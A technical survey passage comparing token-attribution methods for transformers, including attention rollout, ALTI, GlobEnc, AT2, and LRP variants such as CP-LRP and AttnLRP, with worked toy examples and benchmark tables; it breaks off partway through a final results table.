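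Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They compared its scores with those from a form of leave-one-out that replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word marker. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with the leave-one-out scores was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout's advantage comes largely from comparing it with a badly chosen layer. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes, and it did about as well as rollout.

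The result did not hold for a larger model either. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, rollout had a correlation of 0.13 with gradient scores, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared their methods only with raw attention and had used no benchmark with relevance labels independent of the network.

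### Why rollout drifts to the first token

Rollout has a particular problem in decoders. Take the toy review again, with the tokens BOS, "dull" and "funny", but let the model make its prediction at "funny", the last token. BOS can attend only to itself, so its row of attention weights is (1, 0, 0). Let the row for "dull" be (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the row for "funny" (0.8, 0.05, 0.15). After mixing with the identity, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0.4, 0.025, 0.575). If every layer has the same weights, rollout gives the following scores for the prediction:

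| Layers | BOS | "dull" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The second row shows how this happens. After one layer, "funny" has 0.4 of its score on BOS, 0.025 on "dull" and 0.575 on itself. The next multiplication leaves the 0.4 on BOS and adds 45% of the score that was on "dull" and 40% of the score that was on "funny", which makes 0.4 + 0.011 + 0.23 = 0.64. No score moves from BOS back to the words, because the row for BOS has zeros for both. In the theory of Markov chains, which describes random movement between states, BOS would be an absorbing state, meaning one that can be entered but not left.

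More generally, if every position gives BOS at least a fraction *a* of its attention in every layer, the words together keep at most (1 − *a*/2)^L of the score after L layers. At *a* = 0.467, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured, 32 layers would leave the words about 0.02%. The drift towards the first token does not require an attention sink. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that in a decoder built from attention alone, each position's context converges exponentially towards the first token as depth increases, regardless of the text's meaning. The convergence is slower if each position can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens.

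BERT has no strictly absorbing token, but [SEP] comes close. Clark and colleagues found that over 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to [SEP] positions. With the residual connection mixed in, over 95% of any score that reaches [SEP] stays at [SEP] positions at each layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on encoders, and warned that in a decoder it would favour the initial tokens unless one first corrected for how many tokens each position can see. However, according to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), large models show no such convergence onto the first token, partly because the residual connection is often much stronger than rollout assumes. If the residual connection accounted for 90% of each vector in the toy example instead of half, BOS would have a rollout score of 0.22 after three layers rather than 0.79. The paper also reports that replacing the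 fixed half with the mixing measured in each layer brought rollout much closer to gradient and leave-one-out scores averaged over many texts.

So a high rollout score for BOS in a decoder mostly results from the arithmetic. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) appropriately treats R only as a description of how attention would spread information, not of what happens to the vectors.

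### Weighing attention by what it carries

Rollout also counts a unit of attention to BOS the same as a unit of attention to "funny", although a sink's value vector is usually short. A head's output at position i is the sum of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) over the attended tokens j, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. To correct for this, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each token by the length of its term, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, instead of by αᵢⱼ alone.

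Suppose the transformed value vectors in the toy model have length 0.05 for BOS and 1 for each word. Multiplying each attention weight by the corresponding length gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for BOS, 0.05 for "dull" and 0.15 for "funny". Dividing these products by their sum gives shares of about 17%, 21% and 62%, compared with attention weights of 80%, 5% and 15%. "Funny" now has the largest share and BOS the smallest.

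Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the transformed vectors that BERT's attention weights multiply, on the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. The large weights on [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation mostly multiplied short vectors. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that attend to it heavily tend to take little from it. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. Length had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's rarity, while attention weight had almost none. Accounting for vector length should also reduce the first token's score in decoders, where Gu and colleagues found short value vectors too.

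Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method against word alignments made by people. They trained a Transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, attention weights gave an error rate of 29.8% and the lengths gave 25.0%, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two programs designed for the task. Part of the gain came from the end-of-sentence marker, which received large weights but had a short vector. The layer with the largest average contribution also had the lowest error rate, but only when they aligned the English word that the decoder had just read. When they aligned the word it was about to produce, the layer with the largest average contribution had an error rate of 83%.

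Because length doesn't measure direction, "dull" receives 21% of the credit for a "positive" prediction in the toy model, even though it lowers the positive logit. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions would both score highly, even though they cancel each other out.

### GlobEnc and ALTI

Kobayashi and colleagues' scores describe one attention layer. A follow-up by the same group, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), added the residual connection and the normalisation step after attention. For each position, one can then compare the length of what comes from other tokens with the length of what the position keeps:

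mixing ratio = ‖from other tokens‖ / (‖from other tokens‖ + ‖from itself‖)

Rollout assumes a value of about one half. In BERT-like models, the measured ratio was considerably lower.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended this to nearly the whole encoder layer and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. It includes both of a BERT layer's normalisation steps, one after attention and one after the MLP. It leaves out the MLP's own output, because the MLP is not linear and its output cannot be split exactly into a part for each token. The table shows how well different versions agreed with gradient times input on a BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

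| What the method multiplies across layers | Rank correlation with gradient scores |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, half residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
| Lengths, no residual | 0.44 |
| Lengths, half residual | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual | 0.73 |
| Lengths, measured residual, first normalisation | −0.21 |
| Lengths, measured residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

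Standard rollout ranked the tokens slightly backwards. Using lengths and measuring the residual both help a lot. The sharp drop in the second-to-last row shows that accounting for more of the model does not always improve the results. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few extreme weights in the two normalisation steps counteract each other. They suspect that including only one step lets the dimensions with those weights dominate the lengths.

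Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, changed the measure itself. Their method, ALTI, writes the output y of an attention block, including the residual and the normalisation, as a sum of one vector Tⱼ per token plus a constant. It then asks how close each Tⱼ is to y:

contribution of j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁), divided by the total over all tokens

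Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A few extreme dimensions affect this sum less than they affect Euclidean length. A vector pointing in the direction of y scores well, and one pointing away from it scores zero. Like rollout, ALTI multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

The toy model's contributions to the logit, +0.08 for BOS, −0.10 for "dull" and +0.30 for "funny", can be treated as single-entry vectors that sum to 0.28. Subtracting each contribution's distance from that sum gives BOS a score of 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08 and "funny" a score of 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. "Dull" scores zero because its distance, 0.38, is larger than the sum. The shares are about 24% for BOS, 0% for "dull" and 76% for "funny". This is better than crediting "dull" for the positive prediction, but it doesn't show that "dull" counted against that prediction.

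Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods with a deletion test called comprehensiveness. It removes the top-ranked 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averages the drop in the probability of the predicted class, so higher is better. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
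| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also did best in a test that kept only the top-ranked tokens and measured how much of the prediction survived. Across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, its scores varied less than those of the gradient methods. GlobEnc did about as well as gradient × input, which is unsurprising because Modarressi and colleagues had judged GlobEnc by its agreement with that method. Adding the second normalisation step to ALTI made almost no difference, so that step may matter to GlobEnc mainly because GlobEnc relies on vector lengths.

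ALTI leaves out the MLP. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes it by setting a token's value vector to zero and measuring how much the whole layer's output changes at other positions. GlobEnc and ALTI also stop before the classifier. They estimate how much each token contributes to the final [CLS] vector, not how the classifier uses that vector, so the tokens in a review get the same scores whether one asks why it was classified as "positive" or why it was not classified as "negative". A later extension, ALTI-Logit, connects the scores to a particular logit.

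These methods reduce the drift towards BOS in a decoder but do not remove it, because BOS still receives nothing from other tokens. In the three-token example, replacing the attention weights with shares based on length and keeping the half residual gives BOS 25% after three layers instead of 79%, but this rises to 76% after twelve layers.

### Learning which heads to trust

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all combine the heads by a fixed rule. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let data decide instead. Their method, AT2, scores a source, which can be a token or a sentence of the prompt, with a weighted sum over all heads:

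score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × (average attention that head h gives to s while the model writes the answer)

The coefficient θₕ sets how much head h counts. Suppose one head gives 0.60 of its attention to a comma and 0.10 to the number "21", while another gives the comma 0.05 and the number 0.50. In a plain average, the comma scores higher, 0.33 to 0.30. With coefficients of 0.1 for the first head and 0.9 for the second, the number scores higher, 0.46 to 0.11. The paper includes a similar real case. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about an American football game by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly those numbers in the match report, but the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

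To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the sources from training prompts and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources predicted this probability as well as possible. With 2,000 prompts and 32 removals each, training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it happens only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, even if that includes recomputing the attention weights.

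The tests of AT2 used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions, and a version of Qwen trained to reason before answering. One measure was the fall in the log-probability of the answer after removing the five top-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient method throughout. It roughly matched a much slower method that removes sources many times for each answer and fits a new set of scores to the results. Average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 trained on general instructions did about as well as AT2 trained on the task at hand, so the useful heads seem to be much the same across tasks.

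On questions that require facts from two passages among many irrelevant ones, the models also answered better after Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the passages with low AT2 scores. The improvement was larger than when they chose which passages to delete using average attention or the slower approach with 32 removals per answer.

This is good evidence that attention contains enough information to predict the effect of removing text. It does not settle the 2019 dispute, because the raw weights remain unreliable until one knows which heads to use, and AT2 learns that from removals. AT2 also inherits the limits of its target. It adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent two sentences that state the same fact, where removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. Sinks affect AT2 less than they affect rollout, because BOS is not among the sources when those are parts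 of a document, and heads that attend mostly to uninformative tokens can get small coefficients. But each coefficient applies to a whole head, so AT2 cannot discount a full stop inside the document if an otherwise useful head attends to it.

### Learning from human rationales

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a model on attention weights, but this model, ExpNet, learns to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a label. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. A small network turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the token is important.

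Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third, using F1 to measure the overlap with words that people had marked. (For two of the tasks, a language model had marked the words in the training texts.)

| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
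| Best method other than ExpNet | 0.350 | 0.387 (random) | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest score on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it. ExpNet can mark any number of tokens, while the established methods had to mark a fixed number per text: 3 for film reviews, 15 for grammar and 9 for hate speech. Most sentences in the grammar dataset are short, so marking 15 tokens often means marking nearly everything. That would explain why all twelve established methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36 there, below random marking. ExpNet's own grammar score is uncertain, and the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.389, barely exceeds the random score. When Mihaila compared how well the methods rank tokens, which does not depend on a cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

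Rollout's score on film reviews is about half that of random marking. This may be because the three tokens it could select were often [CLS], [SEP] or punctuation, which Kancharla saw rollout highlight in similar sentences. The test compares rollout's selections with words that people marked, so it counts any credit for a special token as an error, even if the classifier depended on that token.

For the same reason, ExpNet's scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Mihaila trained it only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, and the training target was always what a person would find convincing. For the classifier that relies on exclamation marks, AT2's training would reward heads that attend to those marks, while ExpNet's would reward pointing to "wonderful".

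## How can the prediction's own score be divided among tokens?

ALTI and GlobEnc stop before the classifier, so their scores are not specific to a class. Other methods divide the logit itself. Splitting it by block is easy if we hold the normalisation divisors fixed, because the residual stream is a running sum. Splitting it by token is harder, because most blocks work with vectors that already mix several tokens.

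### ALTI-Logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extends ALTI to logits in a method called ALTI-Logit. To find how much each block adds to a word's logit, the method multiplies the block's output at the last position by u, the column of the output matrix for that word. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output of an attention block is a sum of one vector Tⱼ for each position j that it attends to, so position j adds Tⱼ · u. In the toy model, these amounts are +0.08 for BOS, +0.30 for "funny" and −0.10 for "dull", which ALTI could not give a negative score.

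In a deeper model, the vector at position j no longer stands for token j alone. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each position's amount by using ALTI's estimate of how much of each input token the vector contains:

score of token s = sum over layers and positions j of (Tⱼ · u) × (share of s in the vector at position j)

In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its share of the logit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

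ALTI-Logit does not divide the MLP contributions among tokens. It records them as one number per layer, and the token scores add up to the logit only if these numbers are included. A word's score can therefore omit part of its influence. Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP unit that raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". In "William described this", the word "this" activates the unit, which raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies", but ALTI-Logit does not count this effect in the word's score.

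The paper tests ALTI-Logit on pairs of continuations that differ in grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, and ALTI-Logit shows that the model relies on "report" for this difference. Across many such pairs, ALTI-Logit ranked the word that determines the correct form higher than gradient and leave-one-out methods did. A simpler version that ignores the mixing between positions did about as well, except when that word was far from the prediction. The test assumes that a model with the right answer got it from the right word, so it partly measures whether the attributions are plausible.

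ALTI-Logit can credit the wrong tokens because ALTI's shares have no sign and don't depend on the logit. Suppose a position adds 10 to the "positive" logit because its vector contains "funny", but "very" makes up half of that vector. "Very" then gets 5 of the 10, even if its half has no effect on the logit. BOS can also get credit this way, and ALTI-Logit gave it a high score in examples from Llama 3.2 1B.

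### DecompX and information flow routes

DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2023 as a successor to GlobEnc, keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position instead of using such shares. It carries these vectors through the layers and the classifier. To split the output of an MLP, it replaces each unit's activation function with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for that text. Each token's final vector gives its signed part of the logit. This takes more memory, because a text of n tokens needs n vectors at each of n positions.

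Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita (2024), instead maps the paths that matter most to a prediction. It starts from the prediction and works back through the layers, keeping only the connections that contribute more than a threshold to the next vector. It works less well for ranking tokens. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested it on factual sentences with Llama 3.1 8B by removing either the top-ranked tokens or all the others. It did worse than a random ranking on these sentences, but better than random on questions about a passage.

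### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, passes the logit backwards through the network. The logit is the total "relevance" at the output, and each kind of operation has a rule for passing relevance from its output to its inputs. A token's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its embedding.

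A linear layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where xᵢ is an input, wᵢⱼ a weight and bⱼ a bias. The epsilon rule gives each input relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and an output of 4, the sum of contributions of 3, 2 and −1 from its inputs. Ignoring the small constant ε, those inputs then get relevances of 6, 4 and −2.

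The constant ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, the output is 0.01, and without ε a relevance of 1 is split into 300 and −299. With ε = 0.01, they get 150 and −149.5, which add up to only 0.5 because ε absorbs the rest. Biases also absorb relevance, as if they were additional inputs. Otherwise the rule conserves relevance from layer to layer, so the total at every layer equals the logit.

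An activation function turns one number into another, so LRP passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged. This lets LRP divide the MLP contributions that ALTI-Logit leaves whole. In the example about "this" and "movie", LRP passes the MLP unit's relevance back to whatever activated it.

Normalisation is harder because doubling a vector does not change its normalised version. A linear approximation around the actual input therefore assigns almost all the relevance to a constant term and almost none to the vector. Ali, Schnake and colleagues pointed this out in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) and solved it by holding the divisor fixed, which makes the step linear. ALTI-Logit also does this.

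### Two choices at attention

An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between them. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant and send all the relevance through the values. Their version, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), is simple and stable, but it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends.

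Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead divide the relevance of a product equally between its factors. If the product of a weight and a value has a relevance of 0.30, each gets 0.15. The weights' half then goes back through the softmax:

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × [R(αᵢ) − αᵢ × Σⱼ R(αⱼ)]

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and sᵢ is the score that the softmax converted into that weight. When the total is positive, the bracket is negative for any token whose share of the relevance is smaller than its share of the attention, as is typical of a sink. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP again splits the score's relevance equally between them.

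This softmax rule does not conserve relevance. If all N scores are zero, the softmax still outputs 1/N for each token. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a hidden bias and let it absorb relevance. Earlier versions of LRP returned all the relevance to the scores. This can fail badly, because a score of zero may receive relevance that the next rule divides by a number close to zero. When a model answered a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922, the relevance values from AttnLRP and CP-LRP lay between −4 and 4, while those from two older variants reached 10¹⁵ and looked like random noise.

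### Both versions as a modified gradient

Nobody has to program these rules one by one. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that both versions are equivalent to gradient times input in a slightly altered network. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of an embedding by the gradient of the logit with respect to that entry and adds up the products. The alterations leave every output of the network unchanged and only make the software treat certain quantities as constants when it computes the gradient.

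| Operation | What one holds constant |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Nothing |
| Activation function g(z) | The ratio g(z)/z |
| Normalisation | The divisor |
| Attention weight × value, CP-LRP | The attention weight |
| Attention weight × value, AttnLRP | Half of the product |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | Nothing |

One can implement AttnLRP's rule for products by writing the product ab as ½ab + ½ab and holding the second term constant. The gradient with respect to a is then b/2 instead of b, so gradient times input assigns ab/2 to a, and the same amount to b. Arras and colleagues found that this implementation was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. Both implementations need only one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text.

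The table also shows why ordinary gradient times input does not split the logit into parts. Because normalisation removes a vector's length, lengthening the final vector would not change the logit, so the products of its entries with their gradients add up to almost zero. If the divisor is held constant, they add up to the logit, apart from any bias.

With CP-LRP on a model like BERT, the altered network is linear in the token embeddings. A token's score therefore equals the amount the logit would drop if one set the token's embedding to zero and held all the attention weights, divisors and activation ratios fixed. DecompX fixes the same quantities and runs the calculation forwards, so the two methods should agree except in how they handle biases. CP-LRP needs less computation to explain a single logit because it carries only one set of numbers backwards.

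Jantsch and colleagues' layer-wise target propagation (LTP) belongs to the same group. It sends the vector u backwards through the network, with separate weights, summing to 1, for the paths through the queries, keys and values, and multiplies the result by each token's embedding. Weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ would reproduce AttnLRP's equal splitting, while 0, 0 and 1 would reproduce CP-LRP's treatment of attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, LTP had the best overall score on factual sentences, questions about a passage and film reviews, but the comparison of token scores did not include AttnLRP, the method most similar to it.

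### What happens to a sink

The two treatments of attention differ most for tokens such as BOS, because much of BOS's influence comes from the attention it takes away from other tokens. The toy model shows the difference, but AttnLRP also requires the scores before the softmax. Suppose these are 2.77 for BOS, 0 for "dull" and 1.10 for "funny", which give the attention weights of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15.

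CP-LRP returns the direct contributions. AttnLRP first splits each contribution equally between the token's value and its attention weight, so BOS gets 0.04 on each. The relevance on all three weights adds up to 0.14, so the bracket in the softmax rule is 0.04 − 0.80 × 0.14 = −0.072 for BOS. Multiplying by 2.77 gives −0.20. Half of this goes to the key of BOS, which brings BOS's total to 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06.

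| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | +0.08 | −0.06 | −0.72 |
| "dull" | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| "funny" | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Query at the readout position | 0 | −0.03 | |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | +0.20 | |
| Total | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.54 |

For the two words, CP-LRP almost matches leave-one-out. For BOS it has the opposite sign, because it keeps the attention weights fixed and so leaves out the attention the words would gain if BOS were removed. AttnLRP's score for BOS has the same sign as leave-one-out but is far too small, because the method extrapolates from a slight change in the attention score, whereas removing BOS frees 80% of the attention at once. However, leave-one-out may not be the right standard for BOS. If we treat a sink's contribution as a constant, CP-LRP's +0.08 is more useful.

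AttnLRP's attributions also depend on the overall level of the scores, which has no effect on the prediction. Adding 2 to all three scores leaves the attention weights and the logit unchanged, but it changes the attribution for BOS from −0.06 to −0.13 and the attribution for "funny" from +0.22 to +0.35.

However, CP-LRP gives no relevance to the words that turn a head on or off. In a head that matches an object with its verb, for example, the query determines whether the head attends to a matching verb or falls back on BOS. AttnLRP gives some relevance to the words behind that query.

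In the Mount Everest example, CP-LRP focused strongly on the start token (BOS) and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "Context" and "attracts", while AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct number. One likely reason is that CP-LRP assigns BOS a direct contribution in many heads and layers, and relevance that reaches the first position of a decoder cannot leave it. AttnLRP also sends relevance there, but it can offset some of it with negative relevance through the keys. This is only one example, and AttnLRP's developers chose it.

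### Results for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues also ran larger tests. For Llama 2 7B, they removed tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. For the other two models, they checked how often the top-ranked token belonged to the correct answer in a passage. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, answer found | Flan-T5-XL, answer found |
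|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP in every column, but its lead varies a lot. The lead is largest for Mixtral, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. A softmax chooses the experts, and the experts multiply one signal by another, so Mixtral has many products outside attention. For Flan-T5, which has no such experts, the lead is only 0.03. The lead is also small on an image classifier when both methods use a less noisy rule for linear layers, with AttnLRP scoring 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06. That rule alone raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53. Much of AttnLRP's advantage in language models may therefore come from products and softmaxes outside attention.

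LRP also assigns relevance to the units inside the model, and Achtibat and colleagues tested whether these values identify units that affect the output. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small Microsoft model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a relevant MLP unit in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. They switched this unit off and amplified another that AttnLRP had linked to sweets. The model then completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

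### When grouping changes the credit

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that the result of equal splitting can depend on how the program is written. Its example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the product of 2 and 3 gets the other 12, which is then split into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

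| Input | (2 × 3) × 4 | 2 × (3 × 4) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

Both networks compute the same function, so a method that satisfies implementation invariance would give them the same scores. Leave-one-out meets this requirement. Setting any input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each input scores 24 in both networks, although the scores then add up to 72. Treating the product as a single operation with three factors would fix this example, because AttnLRP's rule for that case gives each factor a third, or 8. But someone has to decide which multiplications to group together, and the right grouping may not be obvious from the program.

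The problem also appears in a trained network. You and colleagues built a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits that uses attention without a softmax. Its output depends on the product QKᵀV, which a program can compute as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). They made one copy for each order, with the same weights and an accuracy of about 85%. The correlation between the two copies' scores was 0.79 for AttnLRP, compared with 1 for leave-one-out and for Integrated Gradients. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 in one copy and −0.07 in the other. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance alone doesn't make a method agree with leave-one-out.

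This experiment does not apply directly to ordinary Transformers, which apply a softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V, so a program has to compute QKᵀ first. Groupings could still be ambiguous elsewhere. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the router's weight multiplies a product of two other signals, and a programmer could apply that weight to either signal first without changing the output.

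### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues also question the softmax rule, for two reasons. One is that softmax gives every token the same weight by default when all the attention scores are equal, and they argue that LRP then spreads relevance over tokens that provided no evidence. This objection applies better to older versions of LRP than to AttnLRP, whose rule multiplies by the score. When the scores are zero, AttnLRP passes no relevance back to them, and the hidden bias absorbs it instead. Achtibat and colleagues used the same default weights to justify that bias.

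Their other reason is more convincing. The softmax rule relies on a linear approximation, which can be poor when the scores are large but similar. If ten tokens all have a score of 10, each gets an attention weight of 0.1. Masking one of them changes the head's output by about 0.11 times the difference between that token's value and the average. The approximation multiplies the slope, which is 0.1 times the same difference, by the score of 10, so its estimate is nine times too large before any splitting between factors.

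To see how much this matters, they compared the methods on BERT models for short film reviews (SST) and long ones (IMDB). For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and measured the change in the logit. The "gap" in the table is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
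|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short reviews, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, as it did for the words in the toy model, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. On the long reviews, the two versions correlate with leave-one-out almost equally well, and CP-LRP has the larger gap. So neither version is clearly better for BERT, and the ranking depends on the measure.

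Leave-one-out's own gap is smaller than that of either LRP version, and on the long reviews it is less than half as large. A long review often expresses the same opinion in several words, and leave-one-out gives each of them a low score because the others remain when one is removed. High agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking for removing many tokens. The two measures also use different units on IMDB, where You and colleagues computed the gap by removing blocks of 16 tokens but the correlation from single tokens.

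They then switched individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its errors in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, about 0.30, and switching only the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20.

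The comparison cannot show that the softmax rule is to blame, because CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance, where AttnLRP gives them half. Testing a version that keeps equal splitting but discards the weights' half would help separate the two effects. The study is also limited to BERT and a very small network. It includes no decoder, so it does not test how either method handles a BOS token that receives most of the attention. As in other deletion tests, the unnatural masked texts may distort the leave-one-out scores.

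### Giving credit to positions

Transformers use the order of tokens, so in *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP should give relevance to positions too. They call their method PA-LRP, for "positional-aware". In BERT, the vector that enters the first layer includes a token embedding and a learned position embedding. Suppose the token supplies 0.6 and the position 0.2 of one entry in this vector, and the entry has a relevance of 0.4. The epsilon rule gives the token 0.3 and the position 0.1. A method that reports only the token's part loses the 0.1 and violates conservation.

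Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding instead of position embeddings. It rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on their positions. PA-LRP treats each rotated query or key as the product of a rotation and the original vector, and splits its relevance equally between the two. This works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance to queries or keys.

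Finally, PA-LRP adds up the position relevance from all layers and the relevance of the token's embedding, counting only positive entries. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules for rotary encoding conserve relevance, but this last step does not. It also prevents any token from having a negative score, so "dull" could not count against a positive prediction.

They tested the method on a version of Llama 2 7B that classifies film reviews. In one test they added tokens, starting with the most relevant, and in the other they removed tokens, starting with the least relevant. They measured how strongly the model still gave its original prediction (higher is better) and how far its output was from the original (lower is better).

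| Method | Adding: strength | Adding: error | Removing: strength | Removing: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
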